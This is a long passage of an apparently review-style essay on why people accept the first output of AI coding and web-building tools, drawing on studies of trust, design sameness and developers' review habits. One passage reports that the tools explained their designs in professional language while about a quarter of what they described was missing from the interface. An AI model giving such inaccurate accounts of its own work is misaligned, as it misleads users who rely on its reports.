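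For the salon, booking the same slot from two phones might take two minutes. If a double-booking fault would waste 10 hours and the test reliably exposes it, running the test saves time on average whenever the chance of the fault is above 1 in 300. An owner who knows about the test and skips it isn't saving time overall, but one who has never thought of two customers booking at once can't include the test in the calculation.

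### Mazes, explanations and pay

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond to this trade-off. In five experiments, 731 people recruited online solved mazes by choosing one of four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

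When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they overrelied more in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10), which they could easily solve themselves. Other participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Seeing the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), where checking without it was hardest, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow and didn't reduce overreliance at any size.

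The researchers then made mistakes obvious by turning the route blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, and they overrelied less when the bonus was larger. In the last experiment, participants would give up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

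This is good evidence that people don't accept AI output just because a machine produced it, but it doesn't show that they check as much as they should. Someone who always does half the worthwhile checking will still check more for 50 cents than for 1 cent.

The results may also not carry over to programming, since the researchers leave open whether they apply to tasks with no single right answer. The mazes had low stakes, and the drawn route always showed the AI's mistake, whereas a program may show no sign of a fault when it lets two customers book the same slot. Participants also had only one suggestion per maze, so the experiments didn't test whether people would compare alternatives. If people treat programs like mazes, they will rely on the AI most when a program is large, which is also when it has the most room for faults.

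### Accepting first and thinking later

Programmers can also accept code now and decide about it later. In a 2022 Copilot study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers worked for about 12 minutes on average, then labeled recordings of their own sessions. They used the label "deferring thought" 61 times, for when they accepted a suggestion without fully checking it but planned to do so afterwards. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

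The suggestions that programmers put off reading were about as long as the others, so length doesn't seem to explain the delay. Often there was not enough code to judge yet, because Copilot might offer a program line by line. In one example, it suggests a line that uses a cost function it hasn't written yet. It is sensible to accept the line and judge it later, because accepting takes one keystroke, the line is easy to delete, and the next few suggestions will show whether it makes sense.

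A little over half the time, the programmers checked the code immediately after accepting it. When the researchers counted this later checking, the average time spent verifying such suggestions rose from about 3 seconds to 15. Measuring only the time before acceptance would therefore make these programmers seem far more careless than they were.

The programmers may have checked only some of the rest later in the session, and the researchers didn't measure long-term harms such as security holes. Postponing checks also works less well with coding agents, because reading an agent's whole program may take a day, while checking one line takes a few seconds. By the time the programmer gets to it, the program is already running, so reading it seems even less worthwhile.

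### What the calculation leaves out

Simon would probably have been wary of using a formula to defend the salon owner. He showed that the house seller could calculate the best price to hold out for, but only with nearly complete knowledge of future offers. His main argument was that people satisfice because they generally don't know what they give up by searching or how to weigh one advantage against another. Satisficing may still serve them well, but they won't necessarily stop at the right point.

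The stopping rule depends on an accurate estimate of quality, and unnoticed defects make that estimate too high. Suppose the owner thinks the page scores 85 when it really scores 55, and another page is worth generating only if the expected gain is more than 2 points. At 85, the expected gain is about 1 point, so the owner stops. At 55, it is about 10 points, five times the threshold, provided the owner could tell which page was better. The owner has applied the rule correctly but made the wrong decision. If people tend to be overconfident in generated code, this mistake will be common.

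Waiting for signs of trouble before checking further saves effort as long as faults are noticeable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated data analyses. They started by looking at what the AI had done. When something looked wrong, they turned to whether the results made sense.

Some losses also fall on other people. If customers and staff would lose nine of the ten hours that a fault wastes, an owner who counts only the remaining hour can justify less than 4 minutes of checking instead of 36. The owner can do this out of self-interest, without any bias, but customers still get double-booked. Skipping a check can therefore save the owner time and still be overreliance, because the check may be reasonable once everyone's losses are counted.

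This view has the most trouble explaining how much work people put into the first result. The streamer V5, for example, kept refining the same web project for nearly five hours. Wanting to save time can explain why someone publishes the first page and stops there. It doesn't easily explain hours of repairs without ever trying a fresh start, unless each repair looked as if it would be the last. It may well have looked that way to V5, but then V5 repeatedly misjudged how much work was left.

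### Signs of economy and signs of bias

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a measure called the "Verification Tax", the combined cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. A low figure doesn't show whether accepting the first adequate result is sensible, because it may come from efficient checking or from skipped tests and reviewers who approve everything. To tell which, one would have to compare teams whose software is equally reliable.

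A more revealing test would be whether people adjust their effort when its likely benefit changes. Experimenters could truthfully tell some owners that other versions of their page differ a lot, and tell the rest that the other versions are nearly identical. Owners who weigh effort against benefit should ask for more versions in the first case. They should also test a payment form more thoroughly than a colour scheme, and check less after a long record of good results on similar work. If their behaviour doesn't change in any of these cases, saving effort sensibly is a poor explanation for why they accept the first result.

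Even people who adjust in the right direction can stop too early, so the experimenters would also need to know when people should stop. They could tell participants the true range of quality and the true cost of another candidate, and pay them according to the result. People who are economising should then sometimes stop too soon and sometimes search too long. If nearly everyone still stops too soon after plenty of practice, that would suggest bias.

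The most direct test would require participants to try two finished pages, in random order, before choosing one. Ignoring the second page would then save them no effort, so if they still favoured whichever page came first, saving effort couldn't be the reason.

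## The case that the tools lead people to a single result

A salon owner who asks a coding tool for a booking page usually gets one working page, already running beside the chat box, with a button to keep it and a space to ask for changes. To see a different design, the owner has to think to ask for one. On this account, people keep the first result mainly because the product shows them only one and makes refining it the easiest next step.

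If the product leads people to accept a single result, the same owner should start comparing pages as soon as the tool shows several. If the first result fixes people's thinking instead, showing three pages would change little, because people would stay close to whichever one they saw first. The product explanation is harder to separate from the argument about saving effort, because the toolmaker largely determines how much effort it takes to get a second page, which corresponds to opening the next box in Weitzman's model.

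### One page, a preview and a button

For *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues tried six popular website-building tools, including ChatGPT Canvas, Claude Artifacts and Lovable. Each produced one website per prompt. The tools differed mostly in the text that accompanied the website. Four showed a plan first, and one of those, Replit, asked for more detail if the prompt was very short.

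The website appears in a live preview, so people can judge it by looking and press a button if they like it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes "Accept All" as the main interaction in the kind of vibe coding Karpathy proposed. Such a button lets people decide whether to keep a change, but the screen shows no second design to compare it with.

Earlier tools sometimes offered several results. Barke and colleagues watched programmers use Copilot, and most of them browsed its list of suggestions when they were unsure. This supports the view that the tools lead people to a single result. However, the researchers had shown them the list, and the suggestions were short pieces of code, which take far less time to compare than ten whole booking pages would.

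The technology does not limit a tool to one result. When Anthropic launched Claude Design, a tool for making prototypes and slides, it said that even experienced designers have to limit how much they explore because they rarely have time to prototype a dozen directions. Anthropic evidently thinks people will pay to explore more of them.

### What happens when the user leaves something out

The salon owner never asked for half-hour slots, a white background or a particular typeface, so the tool's defaults determined all three. When people give fewer details, defaults determine more of the result, and two people who give equally few details may get much the same page.

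Anthropic itself warns developers about this problem. In *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, Rajasekaran (2025) writes that Claude makes safe, generic choices unless told otherwise, often producing a white and purple page. In a later guide, Anthropic describes a different default style for Claude Opus 4.8, with cream backgrounds, serif headings and terracotta accents. It calls this style persistent and better suited to restaurants and portfolios than to dashboards or healthcare. The journalist Kyle Chayka noticed the same beige pages and rust-coloured accents in a New Yorker article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic*. A new model can therefore replace one default look with another without making its pages more varied.

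*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) shows that the same models can produce more variety when the request is more specific. The researchers generated one set of web pages from a plain prompt and another from prompts that also specified varied design attributes. They mixed the two sets, and a judge repeatedly removed the page that looked least like the rest. Pages with specified attributes made up 95.1% to 97.7% of those removed with GPT-5.5, and 75.6% to 80.7% with Kimi K2.6. Most of the sameness in this test therefore came from leaving the design open. But software supplied the attributes, and a salon owner who wants a website may not know which ones to mention.

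The result also depends on the model. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 tended to use textured or patterned backgrounds, while Qwen3.6-Plus added more detailed images. These are the researchers' impressions of example websites, but they suggest that trying a second model may be an easy way to get a different page.

*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compares 120 interfaces that five tools produced from the same 24 prompts. It concludes that the tools converged in appearance and layout and varied more in colour. The average visual distance between two tools' interfaces ranged only from 0.119 to 0.151, depending on the pair, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds. It means that all the pairs were about equally far apart, which could be true of five very different designs. To show convergence, the researchers would have needed a comparison,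 such as five human designers working from the same prompts.

Their results on behaviour matter more for the salon. Eight of the prompts were about how an interface works, and one asked for a reservation system much like the owner's. Each of the eight implied two principles of good design, such as preventing errors or letting users undo a step, but didn't name them. Four of the five tools followed at most one of the 16 principles, and ChatGPT, the best, followed six. So a tool's defaults can omit safeguards as well as set the colours. The tools also explained their designs in professional language, but about a quarter of what they described was missing or incomplete in the interface. An owner who reads such an explanation may think somebody has already weighed the alternatives.

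### Seventy-three businesses and their websites

The most detailed evidence comes from *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), a study of websites made by graduate students in a University of Washington course. Each student chose a different real business, built a promotional site for it, and revised the site after showing it to somebody from the business and a possible customer. The businesses included taco trucks, a yoga studio, a veterinary clinic and a Saudi industrial contractor. The course strongly recommended Lovable but allowed any AI tool, and the study included every suitable site, whichever tool the student used.

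The grading rubric rewarded original work that "avoids generic AI aesthetics", so the students had a reason to avoid the obvious design. Of the 83 students who submitted the assignment, 73 had a public homepage that the researchers could compare.

To compare two homepages, the researchers fed a full-length screenshot of each into DINOv3, an image model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers. Pictures with similar content and structure get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two pages, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions, then

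similarity = 100 × (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

The result is 100 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers haven't yet checked these scores against human judgments, so they can't be read as the percentage of similarity a person would see.

The 73 sites make 2,628 pairs, and the average pair scored 22.8 for similarity. Only 38 pairs scored above 70. The most similar pair, at 86, were two IT consultancies with dark opening screens and nearly the same sequence of sections. The median score between a site and its closest match was 49, but a closest match is the highest of a site's 72 scores, so this median would exceed the average in any collection of websites.

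The researchers then used a program that looks for dense groups of similar pages and leaves out those that don't fit. In the main analysis, 64 of the 73 sites (88%) fell into six clusters. The 21 sites in the largest cluster had a banner above a grid of identical cards, and they included sites for two IT firms, a barber and an app for credit-card rewards. Knowing a business's sector removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about its cluster.

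The count of six clusters depends heavily on the program's settings, and the researchers found between three and twelve across 60 combinations. Belonging to a cluster also doesn't make a site a copy. The nine sites outside the six clusters were hardly more unusual on average than those inside, and the most unusual site was in a cluster.

### How many designs were there?

Boussioux and colleagues also calculated an "effective number" of designs, which requires no clusters. For this calculation, similarity runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. With *n* pages, the version they treat as their main figure comes to

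effective number = *n*² / (sum of the squared similarities over all *n*² combinations),

where the combinations count each pair in both orders and each page with itself. Seventy-three pages with nothing in common would score 73, and 73 identical pages would score 1. The real websites scored 12.0. The paper's summary is that 73 separate design problems led to about a dozen designs.

That overstates the result, because most of the drop from 73 to 12 reflects a mild resemblance across the whole collection. If every pair had scored exactly the average, 0.228, no page would resemble any one page more than another, so there would be no recurring designs. The formula would still give 73² / (73 + 5,256 × 0.228²), or about 15.

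The paper also compares the 12 designs with an effective number of 21.6 kinds of business. But the business figure treats any two kinds as completely different, so a taco truck is as different from a restaurant as from an IT firm, while the design figure accounts for partial resemblance. Accounting for partial resemblance among businesses would lower the 21.6, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much variety the tools removed.

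The opening screens, which visitors see first, were also more varied, with an average similarity of 11.2 and an effective number of designs of 24.2. Scores for different crops aren't strictly comparable, but much of the resemblance seems to lie further down the page. When a different image model was used, the two models' results matched only moderately on which sites were unusual (r = 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

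The study had no comparison group that worked without AI, so it shows that the sites resembled one another to some degree but does not yet show that AI made them more alike. Small-business websites already look alike, and Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier research that found growing similarity after 2007, partly because designers used the same code libraries. The students also shared lectures, examples and a rubric, and some pasted the rubric's text into their prompts. The researchers plan to compare the sites with custom-designed ones and with those from template builders.

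It also can't separate the model's tendencies from the platform's templates or ordinary web conventions. Just over half of the sites used Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond for their headings. Playfair is also part of the house style in Anthropic's guide, which suggests the model is the source, but a designer working by hand might also choose an elegant serif for a restaurant. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompts to one model inside and outside Lovable, then to several models within Lovable.

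### Nine people at work

Some students recorded their first working session, talking as they worked. The researchers discarded recordings that came from another task or didn't show live building, which left nine recordings totaling eight hours. Seven of the nine students built mainly through the platform's chat.

In the first round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled what people were doing, what they said and what their prompts asked for. The researchers had not finished checking its labels, so the counts are provisional.

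The recordings contain 54 cycles, each running from one prompt to the next. Typically, a student waited, read the reply, looked at the preview and typed again. The median time from sending a prompt to looking at the preview was 15 seconds. In 14 cycles (26%), nobody judged the result aloud. They may have judged it silently, especially since people talked less later in their sessions.

When students did comment, they seldom mentioned originality:

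| What the verdict was about | Spoken verdicts (of 440) |
|---|---|
| Whether it worked | 185 |
| How it looked | 154 |
| Whether it suited the business | 64 |
| Whether it was original | 15 (3.4%) |

The remaining verdicts were based on other criteria or none. The low figure for originality fits the product account, since a preview of one page prompts people to check whether it works and whether they like it, but they would need to compare it with other pages to judge whether it is distinctive. However, these were first sessions, when most people would be trying to get something working, and someone who said "cool" could have been thinking partly of originality.

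Students also pointed out 92 faults, but for 34 of them (37%) they made no later positive comment confirming a repair. Students could have fixed some of these without commenting or come back to them after the recording ended, so Boussioux and colleagues go too far in concluding that these faults were shipped or dropped. Still, in 18 cases the student's first response was to do nothing, so noticing a fault didn't always lead to an attempt to fix it.

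The prompts became narrower over time. Every opening prompt asked the tool to build something, but only 11% of later ones did. Requests to make the page more of something, such as "professional" or "inviting", rose from none to 56%. These percentages come from just 25 prompts, and some narrowing is inevitable because someone who already has a homepage has little reason to ask for one again. Still, the later prompts were about the page on the screen, so they tended to leave the default choices in place.

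Students didn't tell the tool everything they wanted. In eight cycles where the researchers could compare speech with typing, students voiced 38 intentions but typed only 27 of them. One of the 11 they left out was to use no AI-generated images. People may forget to mention just as much when they brief a human designer, but a designer might ask about what is missing.

Together, these observations offer a plausible explanation for why the sites were similar. The students didn't tell the tool everything they wanted, the defaults filled the gaps, and hardly anyone checked whether the result was distinctive. But nine recordings can't show that any of this caused the similarity. That would require an experiment, such as one that makes some people specify more before the tool generates a page.

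### Feeling in charge of a common design

In a survey after the assignment, students rated how much they, rather than the AI, had led the work at 67 out of 100 on average. They rated the quality of their own sites at 6.1 out of 7. Both ratings had little correlation with how unusual the sites were (0.06 for leading the work and 0.13 for quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Because fewer than 60 students answered, the results can rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

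Boussioux and colleagues call this condition "authored ignorance": people feel they created a design but can't tell how common it is. A builder sees only one website, while the platform has records of thousands. That plausibly explains why nobody objects to a default. The page looks personal to the salon owner because it has the salon's name, prices and photographs.

The survey doesn't test this directly, however, because it never asked students how original they thought their sites were. In the reflections students wrote for the course, 48 of 78 discussed originality or the generic look of AI design, and some described how they had avoided that look. But the instructor graded these reflections, which may have affected what students wrote. Students could also control every detail of a website and deliberately choose a common design, so those who felt in charge didn't necessarily make unusual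 sites.

### Where the tool and the user settle on a design

Shin and colleagues base their argument about when convergence happens on 63 academic and informal sources and their own trials of the six tools. They didn't measure how similar the websites were. They divide the work into choosing a tool, writing a prompt, generating the code, viewing the result, refining it and, optionally, publishing it.

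Shin and colleagues locate the main risk in the first prompt and in refinement. When the first prompt is vague, the model has to turn a mood or a general purpose into hundreds of specific choices. The user can challenge those choices during refinement, but may lack the confidence or skill, and has little reason to try when the page already looks finished. They also list design fixation among the risks at this stage, so they see both the tool's design and the user's thinking as contributing to the problem.

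One example is a website for a Japanese retail chain. Many Japanese websites put a lot of information on each page, but the models produced a minimalist layout, along with a justification based on cultural preference. A person who knew little about Japanese web design might easily have believed that justification.

The recordings fit the claim about refinement, since later prompts mostly adjusted the existing output. They also show that people never included some of their spoken intentions in any prompt, but not that this happened mainly at the first one. As a remedy, Shin and colleagues propose adding some friction, such as a tool that asks about the desired style before it generates anything.

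### One more prompt

A product might also hold people's attention by working only some of the time. In research on animal and human learning, a "variable-ratio schedule" gives a reward after an unpredictable number of responses, as a slot machine does. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises Ferster and Skinner's classic 1957 finding that such schedules produce more persistent behaviour than fixed ones, and that the behaviour takes longer to die out once the rewards stop.

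*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) compares vibe coding to gambling, focusing on what gambling researchers call a loss disguised as a win, in which a player bets 20 cents, gets 15 back and hears celebratory sounds. Thomas argues that a large amount of new code can also feel like a win, even if it contains hidden bugs or nobody can maintain it. A booking page that shows a success message but lets two customers take the same slot would be an example.

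Thomas also argues that people overestimate their control over the results. She quotes the software developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months prompting excessively and built many tools that he later found he didn't use or that didn't work as he had expected. LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) describes a similar "slot machine" effect that keeps developers prompting late into the night.

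This is an argument by analogy, and neither article measures whether unpredictable success keeps people prompting. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) analysed informal accounts by people who build software this way and classed 64% of 132 descriptions of the experience as instant success and flow. One account mentioned a "dopamine hit". Another 13% of the descriptions were about repeated struggles with prompts. These figures show that people often write about enjoying the work, but enjoyment and usefulness can keep people prompting even when success is predictable.

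Intermittent success helps explain a case that the argument about saving effort explains poorly. The streamer V5 kept pasting in error messages, and an occasional successful fix could have made the next attempt hard to resist. But a gambler starts afresh with every pull of a slot machine, and V5 could likewise have gambled on a completely new program. Something else must have kept V5 repairing the existing one, perhaps a chat box that treats every message as a change to what is already there.

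An experiment could compare two versions of a tool that succeed equally often, one failing on every third request and the other at random. After a while, both would start failing on every request. If the pattern of earlier failures affects persistence, people with the unpredictable version should keep prompting for longer.

### Asking for something else

One objection is that a tool that returns one page by default doesn't force anyone to keep it, because people can ask for alternatives. The salon owner could type "show me three different ways to take bookings", or give the same prompt to two tools, as the maker of one of the opinion videos suggested. Rajasekaran's guide shows that explicit direction about typefaces, colours or themes produces more varied designs, and a single sentence of direction may be enough.

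The same guide also shows that simple instructions may fall short. Its recommended prompt includes an instruction to avoid overused typefaces, then a warning that Claude still tends to pick the same replacement, Space Grotesk. The instructions for Claude Design also list design clichés to avoid, according to *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*. Writing such a list takes experience. The salon owner can easily ask for another colour, but asking for a page where customers propose their own times requires knowing that booking could work that way.

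A second reply is that people may keep familiar designs because they like them. Boussioux and colleagues cite research that found cars sold better when their designs were closer to the average. A later study found that people liked unusual designs more after seeing them repeatedly. A booking page may never need the appeal that comes from repeated viewing, since a customer who visits twice a year mainly wants to recognise the calendar and choose a time.

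The students' testers seem to have felt much the same. Sixty-five students described their feedback in detail, and none reported anyone asking for a site that looked less like others. One coffee house owner wanted the opening hours and address at the top, because staff spent too much time answering phone calls about them. The owner of a pizza restaurant adopted a student's site as its official website. Boussioux and colleagues point out that all these people were seeing the sites for the first time, when familiarity helps most. But a common design may be right for a salon even after a hundred visits.

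Similar websites are therefore not in themselves a sign of overreliance. A standard calendar that works and suits the salon is a good result, whoever chose it. The second reply is a weaker explanation of why people keep the first page, because people can prefer a familiar design only if they have something to compare it with. An owner who has seen only the calendar may like it without having turned down the alternative.

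## The case that experienced developers distrust the output and stay in control

A professional developer who builds the salon's booking page may never be in the owner's position. Before prompting the agent, the developer decides how bookings should work and how the database should prevent clashes. The agent then writes one piece at a time, and the developer reads each piece before asking for the next. The developer may well keep the first program, but it follows a design the developer chose.

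On this view, unchecked acceptance is mainly a habit of amateurs, students and people with weekend projects. Professional developers check the agent's output because they distrust it and have to answer for it if it fails. Fixation, saved effort and one-page previews might still explain what the salon owner does, but they would explain much less about what professional developers do.

### Thirteen developers at work

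The best evidence for this is *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers use coding agents and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. Each of the 13 brought a real task, worked on it for 45 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions for half an hour.

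Two of the 13 developers were only debugging, and the other 11 controlled the design of what they were building. Eight of those 11 wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

Most developers also gave the agent little to do at a time, typically about two steps per prompt. Two had plans of 70 steps or more but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Another wrote a long prompt with numbered steps for a new scoring feature, then told the agent to do only the first. Two developers were less strict and let the agent run 12 or 13 steps on a single prompt.

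Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change, for example by reading diffs, running tests or trying out the interface. Three others let the agent lead the programming and didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and the running program. Two of them refused software packages the agent proposed installing, and the third used a debugger when code didn't work as expected. The last developer wrote the code himself and had the agent explain how the existing system fitted together.

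The three who read least were all working on unfamiliar tasks. Huang and colleagues describe the nine careful reviewers as working within their expertise, though elsewhere in the paper they list one of the nine as working outside it. So whether a developer reads the code may depend less on years of experience than on knowing that kind of program. A professional who has never built a booking system could read its code more like the salon owner than we would expect from the job title.

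The survey supports the observations. Respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. When asked which tasks suited agents, 23 said that agents couldn't produce finished code in one go without changes or checking, and five said they could. Twelve said agents were unsuitable for replacing human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they were suitable.

Huang and colleagues conclude that professional developers do not vibe code, which is somewhat too strong. They also say that developers validate everything an agent produces, but the three on unfamiliar tasks validated mostly by watching the program run, which is also how vibe coders judge their results. Unlike vibe coders, these three specified requirements beforehand and overruled the agent along the way.

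The researchers attribute some of this caution to the work rather than the person. Professionals often have real customers and fixed requirements, and they lose time when an agent that lacks the background gets something wrong. The same person may be less careful with a throwaway project. One respondent thought a prototype of around 2,000 lines "can even be vibe coded efficiently".

### What agent users say they check

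A newer survey covers a broader group. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half worked as software developers or engineers, and the largest group had three to five years of programming experience. They reported checking the agent's code in these ways:

| Way of reviewing agent-written code | Share of respondents |
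|---|---|
| Comparing the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspecting diffs | 56% |
| Working out the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Relying on automated tests | 38% |
| Asking another developer | 21% |
| Using another AI tool | 12% |

In addition, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They most often did so because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). These developers reject some of what they get, and the 54% must have had some idea of a better approach.

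But the same survey suggests that unchecked acceptance is not rare. Only 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, and half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Most (69%) also agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the agent. More than half (55%) found large changes across several files hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

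Of the 203 respondents, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, and 140 said line-by-line review couldn't keep up, so at least 42 said both. These answers are consistent only if "careful review" means different things to different people. A developer might, for example, compare a page with its requirements and study its overall approach without reading every line. But that kind of review could easily miss the salon's double-booking fault, which may be caused by a single missing rule in the database.

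### Reviewing code and approving actions

Agents also run commands, open files and connect to other services while they work, often asking permission first. Suppose the salon's agent asks to run a command that deletes test bookings. If the command runs on the live database, it will delete real appointments, and nobody would find that out by reading the finished code.

Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

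They then compared people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code with everyone else. Of the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42). That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data don't establish whether careful reviewers are much more careful about actions, slightly less careful or about the same. They do show that people can review code closely and still often approve some actions without close review.

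Wu and colleagues accept that approving actions without checking them can be reasonable when the actions are familiar or low-risk. The 64% includes developers who approve every web search this way. Developers may also stop approving each action in advance and watch the agent work instead. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

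People who knew about the dangers of agents weren't more careful, which is awkward for the view that distrust leads to control. Among respondents aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness may not cause carelessness, since careless approval might itself lead people to run into more incidents. Still, if distrust reliably led people to check, the respondents who knew of problems should have been the more careful group.

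### Less trust and more use

People often cite the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, as proof that developers distrust AI output. In the 2025 survey, which had over 49,000 responses, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% a year earlier (Stack Overflow, 2025). Over the same year, the share who did not trust the accuracy of the output rose from 31% to 46%. Nearly 77% said that vibe coding, which the survey defined as generating software from prompts, was not part of their professional work.

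The share of people who trusted the output is less clear. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, down from 40%, while The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives 33%, down from 43%. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey added a neutral answer. That could explain part of the fall in trust, but it doesn't explain why distrust grew, since a neutral answer should have drawn people away from distrust as well.

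In 2026 Stack Overflow asked a different question, about when people trust AI output in their work. Stack Overflow (2026) received these answers from 14,304 people:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
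| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow describes this as a huge increase in trust, from 31% to more than 87%. The higher figure combines everyone who trusts AI under any of the listed conditions. A developer who trusts only what they can easily verify would now count as trusting, but might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025, so the two surveys can't show how much trust changed. The 2026 answers suggest that most developers attach conditions to their trust, and easy verification is the most common one.

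They still use AI heavily. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool at work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. They mostly used AI to write code in areas they already knew (67%) and seldom to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems (20%).

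Agent use at work rose over the same period, from 31% to 59% in a year, according to a smaller Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 people described in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026). In that survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention. This figure may overstate how much control they keep, because pressing "approve" without reading is also an intervention.

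### Why people use a tool they distrust

In 2025, at least about a quarter of respondents used AI tools whose accuracy they distrusted. About 80% used the tools and 46% distrusted the output, so non-users could account for at most about 20 percentage points of the distrust.

This can make sense, because a tool needn't be right very often to save time. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, getting and checking the AI's version takes *c* minutes, and the AI is right with probability *p*. If its version fails the check, the developer does the task by hand after all. The average time with the tool is

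*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*,

which is less than *h* whenever *c* is less than *p* × *h*.

An AI tool that is right only 60% of the time can still save time on an hour-long task if its output is quick to check. If generating and checking take 10 minutes, and the developer does the task by hand when the tool fails, the average is 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes. If generating and checking take 40 minutes, the average is 64 minutes, and the developer would be faster without the tool. This may be why so many developers trust AI output only when they can easily verify it, and why they use AI mostly in areas they know.

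The calculation assumes that the check catches every wrong answer. If it catches only half, the average time falls from 34 minutes to 22 because the developer redoes fewer tasks, but one result in five contains an unnoticed fault. A careless developer who measures only the time spent will therefore find the tool more useful than a careful developer does. The careless developer can still sincerely say that they distrust the tool and check everything.

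Some people also have little choice about using AI. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents complained that it was adding more work than it saved and wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Someone in that position may distrust the tool but still use it all day, without enough time to check its output properly.

### What trust depends on

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which people decide how much to trust a tool by judging its ability, its inner workings and whether its aims match their own. People can't observe these qualities directly, so they go by what they can see, such as the code the tool writes or the files it consulted. They may examine this evidence closely or use a rule of thumb, which is quicker but more prone to error.

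Other people's experience also influences developers. Shah and colleagues cite research in which online communities shaped developers' trust, partly by showing how a tool handled realistic, multi-file projects. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 36 of the 99 developers said they started using agents out of curiosity after hearing about them from colleagues or influencers. A colleague's success is useful evidence if the colleague does similar work and checks it well, but otherwise it may only spread misplaced confidence.

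Shah and colleagues followed 71 advanced computer science students, about half of whom had never used Copilot. The students rated their trust in Copilot before and after a lecture in which they saw it demonstrated and tried it on a small task. They rated their trust again after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

Average trust rose throughout. Students said they trusted Copilot more after seeing it produce correct code, seeing how it used the rest of the program, and learning roughly how language models work. Wrong suggestions were a main reason for trusting it less. But after the project, they also stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check its work and do some tasks by hand.

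So trust can grow along with awareness of a tool's limits, which is encouraging if the goal is calibrated trust. But Shah and colleagues measured attitudes, not whether students accepted correct code more often than faulty code. Their study also had no group that worked without the lecture, and a teacher's successful demonstration could raise trust by itself.

Familiarity and stakes should also matter. In Huang and colleagues' survey, eight people called agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks, and nobody called them suitable. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who would accept less AI autonomy in work they were responsible for.

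Wu and colleagues asked respondents how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Most of the rest could reflect people ranking the activities differently, or noise in their ratings. Still, the independence an agent gets seems to depend more on who is using it than on whether it is writing documentation or handling security.

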